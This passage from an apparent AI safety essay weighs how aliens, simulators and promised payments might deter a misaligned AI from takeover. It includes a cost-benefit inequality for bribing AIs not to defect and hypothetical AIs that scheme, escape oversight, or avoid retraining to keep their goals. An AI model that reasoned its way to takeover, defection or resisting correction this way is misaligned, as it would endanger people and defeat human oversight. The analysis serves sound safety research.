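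Defense against expanding aliens is a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but a weak reason to hurry. Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet such aliens in about 500 million years. Having superintelligence ten years sooner helps only if they arrive during those ten years. If they are equally likely to arrive at any time in the 500 million years, the chance of that is one in 50 million. If hurrying raises the risk of an AI takeover by more than that, it makes humans less safe. Even if a misaligned AI fought off the aliens, it might not protect any humans. Waiting ten years would also let rival civilizations claim some territory first, but by Matolcsi's estimate we would lose at most one part in ten million of the reachable resources.

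Naudé admits that he may be projecting human habits onto AIs that evolution never shaped. They might cooperate, keep apart, or study the galaxy from a distance without conquering it. His safest recommendation is more research on the Fermi paradox, which would be worthwhile even if we turn out to be alone.

### Warning other civilizations

Naudé also suggests that humans keep radio silence, which would rule out the proposal to warn aliens about a dangerous AI from Earth. Supporters of the warning would send it with existing transmitters, such as those of the Deep Space Network, when they were idle. The message would tell aliens not to run a program or build a machine from instructions sent by Earth until they had somehow checked who was in charge here. Otherwise, an AI might spread at the speed of light by transmitting a description of itself and waiting for someone to build it.

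Supporters claim that transmitting a warning to aliens would deter AI takeovers. If aliens are on their guard, an AI can't expand as quickly, so it gains less from a takeover and should accept less risk to attempt one. But this changes the decision only for an AI that was already almost indifferent. If an AI valued the gamble of a takeover 10 percent more than staying under human control, a warning that reduced the gamble's value by a millionth would not change its decision. The message might also remind the AI that aliens could exist, since the text would become part of its training data, but publishing the text without transmitting it would be enough for that.

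Naudé quotes several people who think humans should not draw attention to themselves. The scientist Jared Diamond feared that aliens might treat us as we have treated gorillas and chimpanzees. The author David Brin asked whether advanced aliens keep silent because they know something we don't. Supporters of a warning reply that anyone able to harm us could have detected life on Earth long ago from the gases in its atmosphere.

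That reply overlooks that the message would reveal more than the presence of life, which aliens could already detect from the atmosphere. They would also learn that Earth may soon launch an AI that takes everything within reach. Naudé cites earlier advice to avoid looking like "a rapidly expansive civilization", because aliens might attack one before it grew. If a nearby power exterminates species that threaten to spread, the warning could lead it to attack before the AI existed.

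Aliens who believed the warning might also distrust a later, friendly message from humans who had succeeded at alignment. Campaigning to send such a warning could also make other work on AI safety look foolish.

Some people who favor warning aliens think humans should also listen for alien messages. If people expected their own AI to kill them, they might do better to build whatever a message described, in the hope that its senders had solved alignment. This makes sense only if the senders are more likely to be friendly than humans are to solve alignment by themselves. Humans would also be taking the same gamble they would be warning aliens against.

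Broadcasting wastes some transmitter time and perhaps some credibility if nobody is out there. If somebody is, it could help or do great harm, and nobody has a good way to tell which is more likely. Research on how to write such a message avoids this risk because it doesn't require sending anything.

### Promising to reward AIs

Matolcsi has a plan to reward AIs that spare their makers. He published it mainly so that a future AI would find it and see that some humans meant to carry it out. Alexey Turchin also addresses *Message to Any Future AI* directly to an AI. He asks it to use the latest version authorized by him or, after his death, by a person whose identity the AI must work out for itself. Such texts are easy to publish, and an AI that learned from the internet could well have read them.

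The AI could also have read the objections, including Wei Dai's argument that people today can't bind their future selves. Turchin suggests in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an AI would start with an even chance that the survivors would honor the deal. Suppose 90 percent of civilizations that will honor it publish a promise beforehand, as do 60 percent of those that won't. Seeing a promise then raises the AI's estimate from 50 to 60 percent, a small gain that makes an offer of ten planets worth six on average instead of five. Greenblatt doubts that any commitment is needed, except under fairly narrow assumptions.

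Promising planets to an AI that seizes power but spares everyone could encourage takeovers, unless the promise also rewards AIs that cooperate. An AI that lets its makers retrain it may lose its current goals, while one that takes over gets planets to use for them. Matolcsi therefore added a rule for any highly capable AI in a simulation that chooses not to scheme and lets humans align it. The simulators will save a copy from before its goals changed, then later revive that copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and handed power to an aligned successor.

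Humans would have to provide the reward only if they succeed. Matolcsi expects that enough people would contribute to provide one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. If no AI elsewhere ever responded to the offer, the survivors would have wasted that share.

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that humans promise to pay AIs on this Earth that had a chance to help other AIs take over and did not use it. This promise doesn't depend on simulations or distant worlds. Humans would pay most of the compensation after solving alignment, when they would be very rich and could check what each AI had done. An AI that admitted to being misaligned would get something almost immediately, such as being run slowly on a secure computer. Developers can't train AIs to admit this by rewarding the admission directly, because that would teach all of them to confess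 whether or not they were misaligned.

Let C be the value to the AI of the payment, and T the value to it of an AI takeover. Let h be the probability that humans win even if this AI turns against them, and d the probability that its turning makes them lose. Helping humans is then the better choice if

C × h > (T − C) × d.

Suppose humans have a 60 percent chance of winning if the AI helps them. The table shows how large the payment must be.

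| Probability that this AI's defection makes humans lose | Smallest payment that works, as a share of the value of takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 1 in 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% |

The promise therefore works best on AIs that can't do much damage alone, while Matolcsi's is meant for an AI that has already taken over. A roughly human-level AI may also trust humans more than it trusts an unknown future AI that might take power and reward it. But it may still side with other AIs if they make a good enough counteroffer.

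This promise can also become credible in ways that a promise about planets in other worlds can't. Companies can state in public that they owe AIs for work the AIs did not want to do, set money aside, and start paying those that admit to being misaligned. AIs would then have a record of kept promises to go by. Still, the essay's guess is that all this is 100 to 1,000 times less important than alignment.

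### Designing AIs so that failure is less bad

It may be easier to give a superintelligence certain useful traits than to align it fully with what humans want. One example Bostrom mentions is resource-satiable goals, which take few resources to satisfy. He suspects that a host would care more about whether a new AI was cooperative than about what it wanted.

Satiable goals would help even if no host exists. If an AI can get everything it wants from a trillion dollars, humans can offer it as much as a takeover would, so T − C in the inequality is zero and it has no reason to help other AIs win. But an AI that wants very little may still want to be extremely sure of keeping it, and might kill humans to raise its chance of survival from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

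It is harder to tell whether making an AI more cooperative would be good, because an AI that is good at making deals with aliens might also be good at making deals with other AIs against humans. Removing traits such as spite, which few people or aliens would value, seems safer than adding bargaining skills.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes "Plan B AI Safety", in which developers would give early AI systems an active desire not to colonize space, then remove that desire once they had AIs that reliably accepted correction. This would improve the far future mainly if other civilizations settled that space instead and used it well.

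The plan could also be bad for people on Earth. Much of the hope that an AI would spare them rests on how little it would lose by doing so if it had billions of galaxies to settle. An AI that never leaves Earth has only the planet humans live on. It also has less reason to worry about meeting other civilizations, and no use for ten planets as a reward. Even an AI that confined itself to the solar system would need a much stronger reason to leave Earth alone than one that expected to own the reachable universe.

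Developers also may not be able to give an AI a lasting desire to avoid colonizing space. If training fails to give it the other goals they intended, it may fail to give it this one too. An AI that has this desire might also build another AI that doesn't.

Another fallback, from the compensation proposal, is to make each generation of AIs start out with different goals from the last. An AI that is misaligned with humans would then also be misaligned with its successors, so it would gain less by helping them take over. Nobody knows whether developers can do this cheaply. It could also produce several misaligned AIs with conflicting goals, and people might die in a war between them.

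Any of these projects takes researchers away from alignment, and a company that trusted its fallback might accept more risk. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50 percent and a fallback makes the future after a takeover 1 percent as good as an aligned one. The fallback then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of a takeover by more than about half a percentage point.

### Keeping AIs from thinking about distant minds

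Some AI safety researchers would prefer that early AIs not think about aliens at all. To predict a hostile superintelligence in detail, an AI might have to run something close to a copy of it, and the copy might find a way to take control. The AI could also start to believe that a distant superintelligence was simulating it, and do what it thought the simulator wanted. Or it might conclude that an imagined paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI secretly adopted the goal of making paperclips. And if the AI modeled an alien society in enough detail, the simulated aliens might be conscious and suffer.

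Christiano is unconvinced that a hostile mind could escape from inside an AI's own predictions. He thinks researchers should raise crazy-sounding concerns only when they have very strong arguments, or nobody will listen to their real concerns. Yudkowsky answers that the danger arises with an AI that is powerful but deliberately holds back. If such an AI thinks hard about a hostile superintelligence, it may create something smaller than itself that does not hold back.

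No useful task for an early AI seems to require thinking about distant superintelligences, apart from studying questions like the Fermi paradox. According to the compensation proposal, human-level AIs could study the inner workings of other AIs without knowing anything about acausal trade. Keeping them ignorant of it might also make them easier to bargain with. An AI that treats its choice as linked to those of many similar AIs may think that if it defects, they will all defect too. This belief increases d in the inequality, so humans would have to offer the AI more.

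This restriction would do little harm if no other civilizations exist, but it may be difficult to enforce. An AI that has learned some astronomy will naturally come to the question of why we see no signs of other civilizations. Language models can already discuss cosmic hosts at length, so developers would have to filter the training data or train the models to avoid the subject.

It also conflicts with most of the other proposals. Bostrom wants a superintelligence to work out what the cosmic host would approve of, which it can't do without thinking about who the host might be. Matolcsi wants AIs to read his offer and take it seriously. An AI that never thinks about simulators or aliens can't fear them or hope for their rewards, so it might take over without considering those reasons to spare anyone.

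One compromise is to wait, as Finnveden suggests, until both humans and AIs understand these topics better. That makes sense for AIs that humans still control. But an AI that escapes may start thinking about aliens when nobody can check its reasoning, and it will know only what its developers didn't withhold. Developers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried that an AI will obey aliens that exist only in its imagination or that it will not fear intervention by anyone.

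### Whether hope makes people careless

Talk of rescue could make people less determined to prevent a takeover. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares the situation to seeing a friend about to drink poison. You shout that they will die, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save them but leave them paralyzed from the neck down. The page accepts that an AI might keep people alive but argues that such unlikely outcomes should not distract anyone from stopping the race to build it.

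Matolcsi agrees about what to do. He warns readers not to grow complacent, because the AI might kill billions while taking over, might ignore the simulation argument, or might have goals that no decent simulator could reward. Even if Earth survived, humans would lose nearly everything else. But he objects to telling people that AI will almost certainly kill their children while giving little attention to a way to make that less likely. He wants people to stop claiming that the chance of AI killing literally everyone is above 80 percent, or to explain why his argument is wrong.

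Soares is willing to add that aliens might buy a record of someone's brain from the AI, but he doesn't think every warning has to mention it, just as advice to wear a seatbelt doesn't have to mention the possibility that nobody can really die.

Complacency could easily cancel the benefit of outside help. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a takeover, and that a takeover would kill half of all people, as Greenblatt guesses in the Redwood Research notes on fatalities. If the AI's fear of outsiders reduced the share killed to 45 percent, expected deaths would fall from 25 percent of humanity to 22.5 percent. They would return to 25 percent if people became less careful and the chance of a takeover rose to about 56 percent.

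Leaving out the hopeful cases can also lead to bad decisions. The earlier threshold for a one-year delay, a 0.75-percentage-point cut in the risk, was based on a takeover killing everyone. If a takeover would kill only half of all people, the delay has to lower the chance of one by more than 1.5 points to save lives on balance. Governments deciding how long to wait need an estimate of how many people a takeover would kill, including whatever small allowance is justified for intervention by aliens or simulators.
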